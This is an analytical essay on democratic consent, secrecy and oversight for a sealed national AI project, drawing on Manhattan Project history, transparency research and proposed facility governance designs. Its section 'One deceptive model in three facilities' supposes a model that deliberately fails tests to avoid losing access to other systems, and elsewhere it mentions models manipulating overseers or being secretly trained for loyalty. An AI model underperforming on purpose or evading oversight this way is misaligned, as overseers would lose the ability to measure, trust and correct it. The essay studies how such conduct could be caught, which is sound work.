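Defenders of secret work can point out that voters elect governments partly to make decisions that voters can't make themselves. Voters know that governments keep military secrets, and they still elect governments that do. Some disclosures would also defeat the purpose of the work. A government can't ask the public whether to break an enemy's code without prompting the enemy to change it, and an AI project can't publish a training method for debate without giving it to the rival it wants to keep it from. The public can also have a say without every person at risk having a veto, which would block even ordinary projects such as airports.

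The political theorist Dennis Thompson accepted much of this in his 1999 essay *Democratic Secrecy*, but he argued that a government may hide the details of a policy only if citizens can openly debate what kinds of things it hides and why. For example, drivers don't know where unmarked police cars are, but they know that the police use them and can vote for someone who would end the practice.

A sealed AI project could meet Thompson's condition if Congress publicly debated a law that set the project's purpose, limits and overseers. The weights and methods could then stay secret. The Manhattan Project did not meet the condition, because voters did not know there was any policy to debate. Its defenders can reply that in 1942 the project's existence was itself a vital secret. This defense would not apply to an AI project, because China would notice its large site anyway.

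This kind of secrecy covers only what the work requires. It does not justify hiding a danger merely because the people exposed to it would object or sue, as officials did in two other parts of the early American nuclear programme.

### The neighbours of the first atomic test

The Army took the land for Los Alamos partly from farming families, most of them Hispanic. It paid $43 an acre for a large ranch whose owners had hired a lawyer, according to the National Park Service's *Hispanic Homesteaders and the Los Alamos National Laboratory*. The Hispanic homesteaders received $7 to $23 an acre. Some families said that soldiers had forced them out at gunpoint, and one descendant recalled that nobody had translated the Army's letters from English. Descendants sued in 2000, and in 2004 Congress approved a $10 million fund for them.

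The first atomic test, Trinity, took place about 200 miles south of Los Alamos. Ranchers there had lost their land to an Army bombing range in early 1942, before anyone planned the test. The range included almost 35,000 acres that private citizens had claimed, according to the National Park Service's *White Sands New Mexico*. Scientists later assembled the bomb's plutonium core in George McDonald's ranch house. WSMR Museum's *The Trinity Test Site* (2020) notes that the families had protested and that disputes over their compensation continue.

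The project's leaders chose the site partly because it seemed isolated, but thousands of people lived nearby, as National Geographic's *U.S. lawmakers move urgently to recognize survivors of the first atomic bomb* recounts. On 16 July 1945, a few hours after the explosion, Barbara Kent and other girls at a summer camp 40 miles away played in hot white flakes that they took for snow. The flakes were radioactive fallout. The Army told newspapers that an ammunition store had blown up without hurting anyone. Monitoring teams measured radiation above the limits the project had set, but staff evacuated nobody.

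The need for secrecy explains only part of this. The Army's cover story said it might have to move a few people because of gas shells, which gave officers an excuse to evacuate families without revealing the bomb. Moving thousands of people before the test would have been harder to explain. But the bomb was no longer secret after 6 August, and the neighbours could have been among the first to hear about the fallout.

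Seventy-five years later, *Projected Cancer Risks to Residents of New Mexico from Exposure to Trinity* (Cahoon, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) estimated how many cancers the test had caused or would cause. The National Cancer Institute researchers could not follow the exposed people directly because nobody could identify them all by then. They estimated doses from radiation measurements taken in the first three weeks after the test and from elderly residents' memories of what they had eaten. They then applied cancer risks drawn mainly from studies of Japanese bomb survivors to the 581,489 people who had lived in New Mexico in 1945.

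| Type of cancer | Extra cases, 1945–2034 (90% uncertainty interval) | Share of all cases of that type |
|---|---|---|
| Solid cancers, except thyroid and most skin cancers | 210–460 | 0.12–0.25% |
| Thyroid cancer | 80–530 | 3.6–20% |
| Leukaemia, except one chronic form | Up to 10 | 0.02–0.31% |

In the five counties with the most fallout, the Trinity test may account for 17 to 58 per cent of thyroid cancers, but Cahoon and colleagues concluded that most cancers among the exposed people were probably unrelated to it. A family with several cases therefore can't know whether the test caused any of them. If officials had told residents about the test in 1945 and kept a register of them, doctors could have produced much better evidence for both sides.

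Fallout also travelled far beyond New Mexico. *Reconstruction of fallout deposition from U.S. atmospheric nuclear tests* (Philippe, Alzner and colleagues, 2026) combined a model of how particles spread with detailed weather records from July 1945, and found that fallout had reached 46 states within ten days. Its map of where particles landed does not estimate illness, which would be very hard to detect so far away, but it does show that people far from a project may also have a claim to be asked for their consent. An AI accident could affect people in every country, so the consent of one town, or even one nation, would cover only some of those at risk.

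Compensation took decades. In 1990 Congress created payments for people who had lived downwind of the later tests in Nevada, but it left out those who had lived near Trinity. The law lapsed in 2024. Congress revived it in July 2025 and added people who had lived in New Mexico for at least a year between September 1944 and November 1962 and later developed certain cancers. It also raised the payment for people downwind from $50,000 to $100,000, according to Roll Call's *Reconciliation law offers radiation compensation to more people* (2025). Claimants don't have to prove that fallout caused their illness, which is sensible because no one could prove it.

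On 17 November 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced that it had awarded more than $1 billion to newly eligible people. It had received over 67,000 claims and approved over 14,000 since the revival, though these figures also include uranium workers and people who lived near nuclear waste. A congressional source quoted in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *After Decades, Relief for Some Harmed by the Nuclear Weapons Industry* expected about 125,000 people to benefit from the expansion.

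The amended law, U.S. Congress' *Radiation Exposure Compensation Act* (2025), contains an apology and acknowledges that the tests put people's health at risk for national security. Its fund closes at the end of 2028. New Mexicans who were adults when the test took place had to live past 98 to claim in person.

### Radiation experiments on patients

The Manhattan Project's doctors hoped to use the amount of plutonium in workers' urine and faeces to calculate how much they had absorbed. To find the ratio between the two, they injected hospital patients with known doses. Between April 1945 and July 1947, doctors gave plutonium to eighteen people, uranium to six, polonium to five and americium to at least one, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation. Most of the plutonium patients probably never knew what they had received.

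The research had a serious purpose, and its results helped protect plutonium workers for decades. The plutonium may not have killed any of the patients, some of whom lived for many years. But doctors used their bodies without asking, and that would have been wrong even if every patient had stayed healthy.

In April 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission adopted a rule that such experiments must offer some hope of helping the patient, and that doctors must certify the patient's consent. Colonel Haywood gave his order to keep embarrassing experiments secret that same month. A chapter on the injections in the Department of Energy's *Human Radiation Experiments* suggests that the rule and the order were connected. The injections had broken the new rule, so publishing the results would have embarrassed the Commission. The main report on them was not available to the public until 1971, even though plants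 were using its findings.

Within a month, officials had also extended the secrecy order beyond experiments to routine health checks on plant workers and to accidental exposures, according to a memo cited by the Department of Energy. A colonel objected that only deliberate experiments needed to be secret. For decades, officials told the public that they kept such work secret purely for national security. When Haywood's memo came out in December 1994, Deseret News' *Fear of suits bad publicity fueled secrecy* (1994) pointed out that this had not always been true.

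*American Nuclear Guinea Pigs*, a congressional report published in 1986, described 31 radiation experiments on about 695 people but attracted little attention. The public response was much stronger in 1993, when the reporter Eileen Welsome published the names and life stories of several patients who had been injected with plutonium. President Clinton then appointed the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments to investigate experiments from 1944 to 1974, according to the committee's *Executive summary and guide to final report*.

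In October 1995 the committee reported that it had identified about 4,000 experiments, most of which used traces of radioactive material that were unlikely to harm anyone. It also found that officials had discussed consent rules early on but had often failed to publish them or pass them to the researchers, according to a summary by the physics organisation AIP. The committee recommended compensation for people who had been unable to pursue a complaint because officials concealed information to avoid embarrassment or lawsuits. Clinton apologised, and in 1996 the government agreed to pay $4.8 million to settle claims over twelve of the injected patients, nearly all of whom had died.

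An AI project could likewise test how well a model persuades unsuspecting users, then classify the results because the method was sensitive. A project may have good reason to hide how it ran such a test, but the people it tested should learn that they took part.

### Whether openness makes people accept decisions

Many supporters of transparency expect it to increase trust. The experiments give them only partial support.

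In *When Does Transparency Generate Legitimacy?* (2014), Jenny de Fine Licht and colleagues had participants read about representatives making a decision at a school. The descriptions varied in how open the process was and whether the representatives explained their decision. Openness could make participants more willing to accept the process, but they accepted a closed-door process about as readily if the representatives carefully justified the decision afterwards. A fully open process gained more acceptance only when the representatives had debated unusually thoughtfully. In another experiment published that year, de Fine Licht found that openness helped less when a decision involved trade-offs with human life and health.

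In a Dutch experiment, Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen (2010) showed some participants the minutes of a local council's meetings. Those who read the full minutes thought the council less competent than those who read nothing did, and those who saw only a restricted version thought it less honest. Readers of a heavily redacted AI safety report might well react like those who saw the restricted minutes.

Giving people a vote can have a larger effect. Benjamin Olken (2010) studied 49 Indonesian villages that were choosing local development projects, such as roads or wells. Some villages were randomly assigned to vote directly, while the others left the choice to a meeting attended mostly by local leaders. Villagers who had voted were much more satisfied, although the two methods led to fairly similar projects.

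None of these studies involved military secrets or catastrophic risks, and they recorded people's first impressions of a short description rather than trust built over years. Even so, the results suggest that an AI project should not expect disclosure to make it popular. A skilful explanation after the fact might win more acceptance than honestly showing people the process, without giving them any say in it. The better reason to disclose risks is that the people who bear them are entitled to know.

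### American opinion on AI in late 2026

Americans are worried about AI. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, published in October 2026, found that 64 per cent of US adults thought so, including majorities of both parties, while 8 per cent thought AI was developing too slowly. In November, Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in each. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73 per cent of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

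These figures are consistent with either support for secret development or opposition to it. Someone who fears dangerous models may want them kept at an isolated site, where terrorists and rival states can't reach them. Someone else with the same fear may want the work done in the open, where more people can find mistakes. A third person may want nobody to do it at all. To tell these views apart, pollsters would have to ask people to choose between specific arrangements, such as a sealed site with cleared inspectors or an ordinary company that publishes its test results. The answers would probably depend on whom people trusted to run the site.

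The polls weaken one part of the democratic case for secrecy. A government can fairly presume that voters consent to secret work when they broadly support its aim. But if most voters think AI is already moving too fast, the government can't presume that they would support a secret project to speed it up.

### A computing centre near Ypsilanti

A dispute in Michigan shows what happens when neighbours learn about a partly secret project before construction. The University of Michigan and Los Alamos National Laboratory plan a $1.25 billion computing centre in Ypsilanti Township for national security work and for research in medicine, clean energy and other fields, though not for developing frontier AI. Giella (2026) reports in *Michigan community vows to fight back against billion dollar "data center"* that Los Alamos has confirmed researchers would use the centre for work on nuclear weapons.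 In November 2026 the university's governing board voted 7–1 to spend $785 million on construction.

The university pays no property tax and is exempt from local zoning law, so the township could not refuse permission. The township's board formally opposed the project anyway. In August, local officials complained that far too many details were secret (Gardner, 2026, *U-M affirms Ypsilanti $1.2B computing center site; township officials vow fight*). University leaders first joined a town hall meeting about the project in September (CBS News, 2026, *Ypsilanti Township residents oppose University of Michigan data center plan*), where residents spoke of "enormous distrust" (Allnutt, 2026, *University of Michigan's Ypsilanti Township computing center plans meet with anger*).

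The university has since tried to win people over. It has promised the area $5 million over five years and is looking at cooling systems that would use treated waste water instead of drinking water. It also sent residents leaflets saying that the building was a "research computing center" and not a data centre (Gault, 2026, *University of Michigan Mailer Promises Its Data Center Isn’t Really a Data Center*). After the vote, township officials promised to use every legal means to stop the project, according to *‘We don't want your community benefits’* (Allnutt, 2026).

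The project has a reasonable claim to democratic authority, because voters across Michigan elect the university's board. But the people who would live beside it make up a tiny share of those voters. Paul Brown, the only board member to vote against the project, objected that the university had not properly consulted those most affected. The board also approved the money before an environmental report was finished, so residents could not read the report before the vote.

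Most of the complaints concern water, electricity, noise, land and possible tribal burial sites, which nobody needs a clearance to discuss. The university could have published its estimates and held the September meeting before it chose the site, without revealing anything about nuclear weapons. It might still have failed to persuade the neighbours, since many Americans oppose large data centres for reasons unrelated to secrecy. Unlike the families near Trinity, these neighbours can protest, lobby and go to court before construction starts.

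### What a secret project could still tell the public

Publishing an AI project's purpose and budget can give the public back some of the say that isolation removes. This would help most at the beginning, while voters can still reject the project. American intelligence agencies resisted publishing even their total budget for decades, until a 2007 law forced them to. The first figure published under the law was $43.5 billion. Publishing the total each year since then has caused no obvious harm, because a total reveals very little about methods. An AI project could likewise publish its total cost, its private partners and its purpose. A stated purpose would also let outsiders notice if the purpose changed, as the Manhattan Project's did during the war.

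Public risk reports would tell people what could go wrong, how likely the project's staff think it is and who approved the risk. Anthropic already publishes such reports, and METR has publicly disputed parts of them. A classified project might not have to publish them. In 1981 the Supreme Court considered whether the Navy had to publish an environmental study before storing nuclear weapons in Hawaii. Because the Navy would neither confirm nor deny that it planned to store any there, the Court ruled that the public could not find out whether it had obeyed the law. Congress would have to explicitly require an AI project to publish an unclassified report, and give someone outside the project the power to challenge what the report leaves out. Otherwise the public could end up suing for blacked-out pages, as it has over the federal testing framework.

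Ordinary citizens can also decide some questions without seeing any secrets. In 2016 the government of South Australia asked a jury of more than 300 randomly chosen residents whether the state should store other countries' nuclear waste. They heard experts over several weekends, and two-thirds said the state should not do so under any circumstances. Their reasons included distrust of the government and the lack of consent from Aboriginal communities. The government later dropped the plan. A similar panel could consider how much risk an AI project may take, or which uses it should never allow. The panel could not check whether the project obeyed, so overseers with security clearances would have to enforce its decisions as rules. It would also have to meet while the government was still willing to accept a refusal.

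Scheduled declassification comes too late to give anyone a say, but it can change how officials behave. Under a 2009 executive order, most historically valuable American secrets become public automatically after 25 years, unless an agency obtains an exemption. The order does not cover nuclear weapons information. Twenty-five years would be far too long for AI, where rivals often match a model within a year or two. A better default would be to release test results, incident reports and the names of those who approved major decisions after two years, while keeping methods and weights secret for longer. Any official who wanted a delay would have to justify it to someone outside the project. Haywood's memo became public after 47 years. An official who expected to answer for such a memo in two years would probably think harder before writing it. He might also stop putting his reasons on paper,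 so the law would need to require officials to record them.

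## Facility designs that combine isolation with oversight

A facility that keeps out spies and still lets overseers do their work has to treat each kind of information differently. For example, a secret AI project could publish its budget on its first day and its incident reports after two years, but it could never publish its weights.

### Six kinds of information

The table below gives one possible division. The deadlines are suggestions, and no existing project follows this scheme.

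| Information | Harm if a rival learns it | Value to an overseer | Who could see it, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Very high: the rival can run the model at once | High for testing; a copy is unnecessary | Evaluators use them on site; nobody takes them out |
| Training methods | High, and lasts for several models | Medium: they can show whether training rewarded bad behaviour | Evaluators on site; the public once rivals have caught up |
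| Measured capabilities | Usually low, sometimes high | High | Cleared overseers within days; the public learns at once which agreed thresholds a model has crossed, and the scores after two years |
| Safety incidents | Low once staff have fixed the flaw | Very high | Evaluators at once; cleared overseers within three days; a public summary within 90 days |
| Instructions and goals given to models | Low, except for secret missions | Very high | General rules public before use; secret missions to cleared overseers |
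| Budget and purpose | Very low | High | The public before work starts, then yearly |

The need to protect model weights and training methods justifies most of the physical isolation. Harris and Harris point out that a thief who copies the weights eliminates the owner's lead in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The owner might still get better results from the same model by running it on more chips. Researchers whom Harris and Harris interviewed generally believed that a single new method could let a rival train models ten times as efficiently.

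Most other information is less dangerous. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, argued in a 2026 report on automated AI research that leading American and Chinese companies probably already know most of the general facts about how capabilities grow, though this is a judgement rather than a measurement. If so, publishing those facts would hardly help either side. IFP makes an exception for new breakthroughs.

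IFP also wants Congress to make companies publish the documents that describe how their models should behave, as OpenAI and Anthropic already do. These documents cover a model's general values but not the specific tasks an agency gives it. Cleared overseers would have to check that the project had trained the model on the published version and had not secretly trained it to be loyal to one person.

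The facility can keep weights in the enclaves and methods on the research network, where evaluators work beside the staff. The project could send copies of test results, incident reports and model instructions to a reading room at the edge of the site, where a congressional expert could study them without access to the research network.

Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish proposed secure reading rooms for outside auditors after a model from the French company Mistral leaked in January 2024. An auditor would hand over her phone at the door, work freely with the full model inside and carry nothing out. The three worried that without such rooms, companies would respond to leaks by limiting auditors to black-box access.

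### Results that give away a method

Suppose a project announces that its newest model scores 75 per cent on a difficult test, up from 40. The score alone reveals little. But if a rival also knows that the new model took no more computing to train than the last one, it can infer that the project has found a better method. If the rival also learns that all the improvement came on tasks that need a long memory, it will know where to look for that method.

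The project could avoid this by announcing only that the model has crossed a threshold set in advance, such as being able to help an amateur make a biological weapon. Cleared overseers would see the exact scores and how much computing was used. A treaty would complicate this, because foreign inspectors might already know how much computing the site had done. The project would then have to choose broader thresholds or publish later.

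Disclosure is harder when the method itself is the danger. If a new training method makes models more deceptive, evaluators cannot fully explain the risk without describing the method. They could still tell outsiders how much more often the models deceive people and whether the project has stopped using the method. A rival would learn that the project had a troublesome method but not how to copy it.

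Officials may also argue that a harmless fact becomes dangerous when combined with others, and sometimes they will be right, as with the test score and the computing total. But the same argument could justify hiding almost anything, so someone outside the project should be able to require them to name the specific conclusion a rival could draw.

### Seven safety features for a national project

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse assumes that the US government has already brought AGI development into a single project, without taking a position on whether it should. Her seven safety features come from interviews with AI safety and governance experts and from precedents in other fields.

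| Feature | What the project would do | Main support besides interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Report risks every quarter, after each set increase in computing, and when a model shows a listed ability; run a dissent channel | Government systems for urgent warnings and dissent |
| Pauses | Let any technical employee halt a training run | Aviation, factories and workplace safety rules |
| Board | Let independent experts approve or forbid major steps | Nuclear safety agencies |
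| Audit and risk monitoring | Appoint specialist auditors, and a separate team to estimate the chance of catastrophe | Federal inspectors general; a 1983 study of risk assessment |
| Geopolitics division | Track rivals and plan for crises, including a coup inside the project | Mistaken fears of German progress during the Manhattan Project |
| Verification | Develop ways to check treaties, at a national laboratory | Joint US-Soviet work on monitoring nuclear tests |
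| Automated research plan | Limit how far AI may speed up research and what it may control | Mostly reasoning |

The board is the most important of these. Congress would give it legal power over training at each new scale of computing and over specified research uses of finished models. Hastings-Woodhouse modelled its membership on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The president would appoint up to five experts with the Senate's approval, and no more than three could come from one party. Unlike that board's recommendations, the AI board's decisions would be binding. The closest precedent is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), whose commissioners set binding rules for nuclear power stations.

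The project would need the board's approval before and after the main training run, before using the model internally, and before giving it access to new systems or data. Each time, the technical team would have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is safe. A supermajority of the board would have to accept it.

An engineer who saw an immediate danger could tell a designated duty officer to stop the training run without waiting for the board, and the officer would have to do it. The duty officer would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The engineer might then have an hour to justify the halt in writing. If the threat seemed credible, the board and a senior official would hear of it within several more hours.

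Less urgent disagreements would go through the dissent channel. At some agencies, such a channel only informs leaders that someone objects. Hastings-Woodhouse prefers the NRC's version, in which a three-person panel reviews the technical dispute and makes a decision that the employee can appeal. A surrogate could argue the case to keep the employee anonymous. Under strict compartmentation, though, managers could often guess who had complained, because only a few people would have seen the disputed result.

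The precedents show that organisations can run such arrangements, but none has been tested at a frontier AI project. The clearest measurement comes from CRITIC, the system American agencies use for urgent intelligence, which in its first year cut the time such reports took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. This is good evidence that messages can travel faster, but not that a nervous engineer will send one.

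The factory comparison has a similar weakness. Toyota lets any worker on the production line pull a cord to stop it. A worker can usually see a badly fitted door, but an AI engineer may be unsure whether a strange result means anything. Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal for the risk team goes further than its source, a 1983 study in which the National Research Council warned against letting managers' preferences influence estimates of risk but did not recommend entirely separate staff.

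### Gladstone's nuclear chain of command

Hastings-Woodhouse mostly leaves concentration of power out of her study, but Gladstone's Harris and Harris consider it one of the main dangers. They expect security to keep the group in charge small and fear that a political appointee could end up with more power than any leader in history. They asked specialists in nuclear deterrence how the United States keeps urgent, secret decisions under civilian control.

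Several ideas came from these conversations. The project would decide beforehand which choices operators could make immediately and which they must pass to someone more accountable to voters. Several people would have to approve major decisions independently, perhaps with codes or keys. Someone would regularly check the people in the chain of command for signs of duress or foreign influence. If a model were very persuasive, nobody would be allowed to question it alone.

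Harris and Harris also want overseers to talk directly and constantly to researchers, who would have a duty to report problems. The project would need to be able to halt if it suffered a serious security breach, if evidence suggested that controlling superintelligence would be too difficult, or if oversight was close to failing. Harris and Harris do not say who would order the halt.

Much of this design consists of questions for a future project to answer, and Harris and Harris acknowledge that nobody has experience designing such oversight. Direct contact with researchers is the best-supported check because it addresses the complaints they heard about filtered information. The other checks rest mainly on the nuclear analogy.

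The analogy with nuclear weapons fails in two ways. As Harris and Harris point out, a nuclear operator can do only a few things with a weapon, while a user can ask an AI model for almost anything. More seriously, American nuclear rules prevent a rogue officer from launching a missile, but nobody has the legal power to veto a launch order from the president. An AI project that copied these rules would be well protected against its operators but would have little protection against the president.

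Two of Gladstone's other proposals would make oversight harder. Harris and Harris want Congress to provide money that does not expire at the end of the year, so that budget disputes cannot freeze the project, and they accept that Congress would lose some control. They also think the project must include offensive operations against rival states. Governments guard such operations closely, and officials could cite them to keep overseers away from the rest of the project, so a separate agency should run the operations.

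*Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Harrigan, 2026) proposes that the Pentagon assess the value of a centralised, highly secure AGI project under its own leadership, including the project's chain of command, size, location, staff and security. The Pentagon would report to the congressional armed services committees every year, but the assessment would not have to consider an independent board or outside inspectors.

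### One deceptive model in three facilities

Suppose a team is measuring how well a new model can hack into computers. A tester notices that the model has failed tasks it could easily have solved. The model wrote in its reasoning that a high score might make it lose access to other systems. Researchers at the site already use the model to write code for its successor.

| | Company with sealed weights and open staff | Air-gapped site with resident evaluators | Classified national project with a binding board |
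|---|---|---|---|
| Who learns within an hour | The tester's team and any colleagues they ask | The tester's team, and evaluators if they are watching | The tester's team, the duty officer, and the audit and risk teams |
| Within a day | Managers and much of the technical staff | Managers and the evaluators | The board and a senior official |
| Within a month | State officials, if the law covers the incident | The same, plus the company's board | Cleared members of Congress, if the law sets a deadline |
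| When the public learns | After a company report, leak or resignation | When the evaluators publish, after redactions | Possibly never |
| Who can stop work | The company's leaders | The company's leaders, unless a law gives evaluators the power | Any technical employee for a short time, then the board; also the president |

At the company with open staff, the tester can ask other teams whether they have seen anything similar, and by evening she may have several examples. If the company is in California, SB 53 may also require it to tell the state. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

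It is less clear whether this incident counts. An analysis by the California State Assembly explains that a model's deception is reportable only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The team was testing hacking, so the exception probably does not apply. But the deception must also show a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and the company's lawyers could dispute that. If another team had caught the same model in a test for deception, the company would not have had to report it. The exception is sensible because researchers provoke deception all the time and the state could not usefully read about every case, but it also gives companies a reason to describe their tests broadly.

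Every three months, large developers must also send California officials assessments of the risks from using their models internally, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. The public would not see these, because the law, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, provides for confidential summaries. California can seek fines for violations but can't order a developer to stop using a model.

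Other rules have been enacted or proposed. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) covers similar laws in New York and Illinois. IFP describes a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would cut the reporting deadline to 72 hours, and Stan reported that Senate negotiators wanted the power to block unsafe models. The administration's Super Intelligence Force may recommend reporting rules early in 2027 (Wasinger and Yang, 2026, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense*). Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*), so the executive branch would be proposing rules for a project it might later run.

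At the air-gapped site, the tester cannot take evidence home, but she can show it to an evaluator down the corridor. The evaluators can read the logs, rerun the test on the same copy of the model and look for earlier cases that managers missed. They should discuss the problem in person or on paper, because a model with wide access to the internal network might be able to read messages about itself.

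Under agreements like today's, those evaluators could warn the company's board and eventually publish, but they could not halt anything. If the company decided to keep using the model, it might finish training the successor before the evaluators' report came out. Congress could prevent this by giving an inspector the power to suspend a model's internal use, as the CDC can suspend work at a military laboratory.

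A national project with Hastings-Woodhouse's rules would probably react fastest. The duty officer could stop the successor's training within minutes, although somebody would also have to take the first model out of use. Without those rules, the project's director could decide alone, and cleared members of Congress might hear about it at their next briefing.

Even with the rules, Congress could learn of urgent problems late. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes sending urgent warnings to the board, executive officials, auditors and risk team, but not directly to legislators. An inspector general's regular report reaches Congress only twice a year. California's SB 53 would not fill the gap, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. Sending every halt notice to the cleared committees and the board at the same time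 would solve most of this problem with little risk to security.

### Cost and delay

Oversight costs little compared with the facility. IFP recommends at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which would pay for 184 staff. That is about 0.03 per cent of the roughly $300 billion that large cloud companies expected to spend on infrastructure in 2025, according to Harris and Harris. Ten times as much would still be only about 0.3 per cent.

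Skilled people are harder to find than money, and isolation makes them less productive. Volkov and colleagues did not know whether working in a secure room would reduce auditors' productivity by 20, 50 or 90 per cent. If a company admitted six auditors, they would do the work of 4.8 people in the first case, three in the second and 0.6 in the third.

Pauses also delay training. Suppose 500 technical employees can each halt training for an hour. If each raised one false alarm a year, the project would lose 500 hours, or nearly 6 per cent of the year. At one false alarm each per decade, the loss would be about 0.6 per cent. A saboteur could abuse the rule, but he would draw attention to himself each time and delay training by only an hour unless someone more senior agreed with him.

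The board's reviews could take longer. If the project led its nearest rival by 26 weeks and each of the four approvals took three weeks, reviews would use up 12 weeks, almost half the lead. Teams could shorten the reviews by preparing the evidence during training. But Hastings-Woodhouse thinks researchers do not yet know how to write a convincing safety case for models much more capable than those of 2025. She accepts that her rules would therefore delay AGI, possibly for a long time.

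A country that fears losing a race will find this hard to accept. Harris and Harris answer that a lead is valuable partly because it gives researchers time to learn how to control the technology, so using some of that time for safety work does not waste the lead. IFP adds that during a pause in the riskiest work, developers could use their chips for safety research or to serve more customers with existing models. A sealed project could easily do safety research, but it could not serve those customers because its models could not leave the site.

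### When the executive ignores its board

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, investors demanded his return, and he was back within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board. A former OpenAI researcher later told Harris and Harris that "the function of the Board is to pretend to oversee the company", although some current employees disagreed. The old board had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not make the staff accept its decision.

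A president could also get around a board by ordering the staff to continue, dismissing the board's members or leaving their seats empty. President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, an NRC commissioner, in June 2025, even though the NRC has binding powers. That year the Supreme Court let several similar dismissals at other agencies stand while lawsuits continued, so a law protecting the board's members might not survive a challenge.

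Vacancies on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board weaken oversight while the weapons plants keep running. Under Hastings-Woodhouse's design, the project can't pass a checkpoint without the board's vote, so an empty board would stop it. A president who wanted the project to continue would have to nominate members and get them through the Senate. The president could still nominate people who would approve everything, so the law should specify members' qualifications.

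Congress could also make the board's refusal harder to ignore by banning public spending on any training run the board had not approved. This would work poorly if investors paid for the chips. Making the companies that run the site liable for unapproved training might be more effective, because executives and engineers would have to worry about a later administration prosecuting or suing them.

Chips that work only with a valid licence could eventually help as well. Hastings-Woodhouse mentions this idea, which comes from RAND and may take several years to develop. If the board issued the licences, the project could not simply carry on after a refusal. Whoever controlled the building could probably find a way around the licence requirement eventually, but would need help from engineers who knew they were breaking the law.

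A president might have a good reason to override the board, for example if a rival was about to use a dangerous model and only the new model could stop it. Hastings-Woodhouse tries to leave strategy to elected leaders and technical safety to the board, but she admits that the two overlap. Congress could allow an override if the president signed a written explanation, sent it to the cleared committees within a day and publicly acknowledged the override. It would lapse after 30 days unless Congress voted to extend it. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 sets similar deadlines for military action. Presidents have often disputed or stretched those deadlines, but they have usually sent Congress the required reports.
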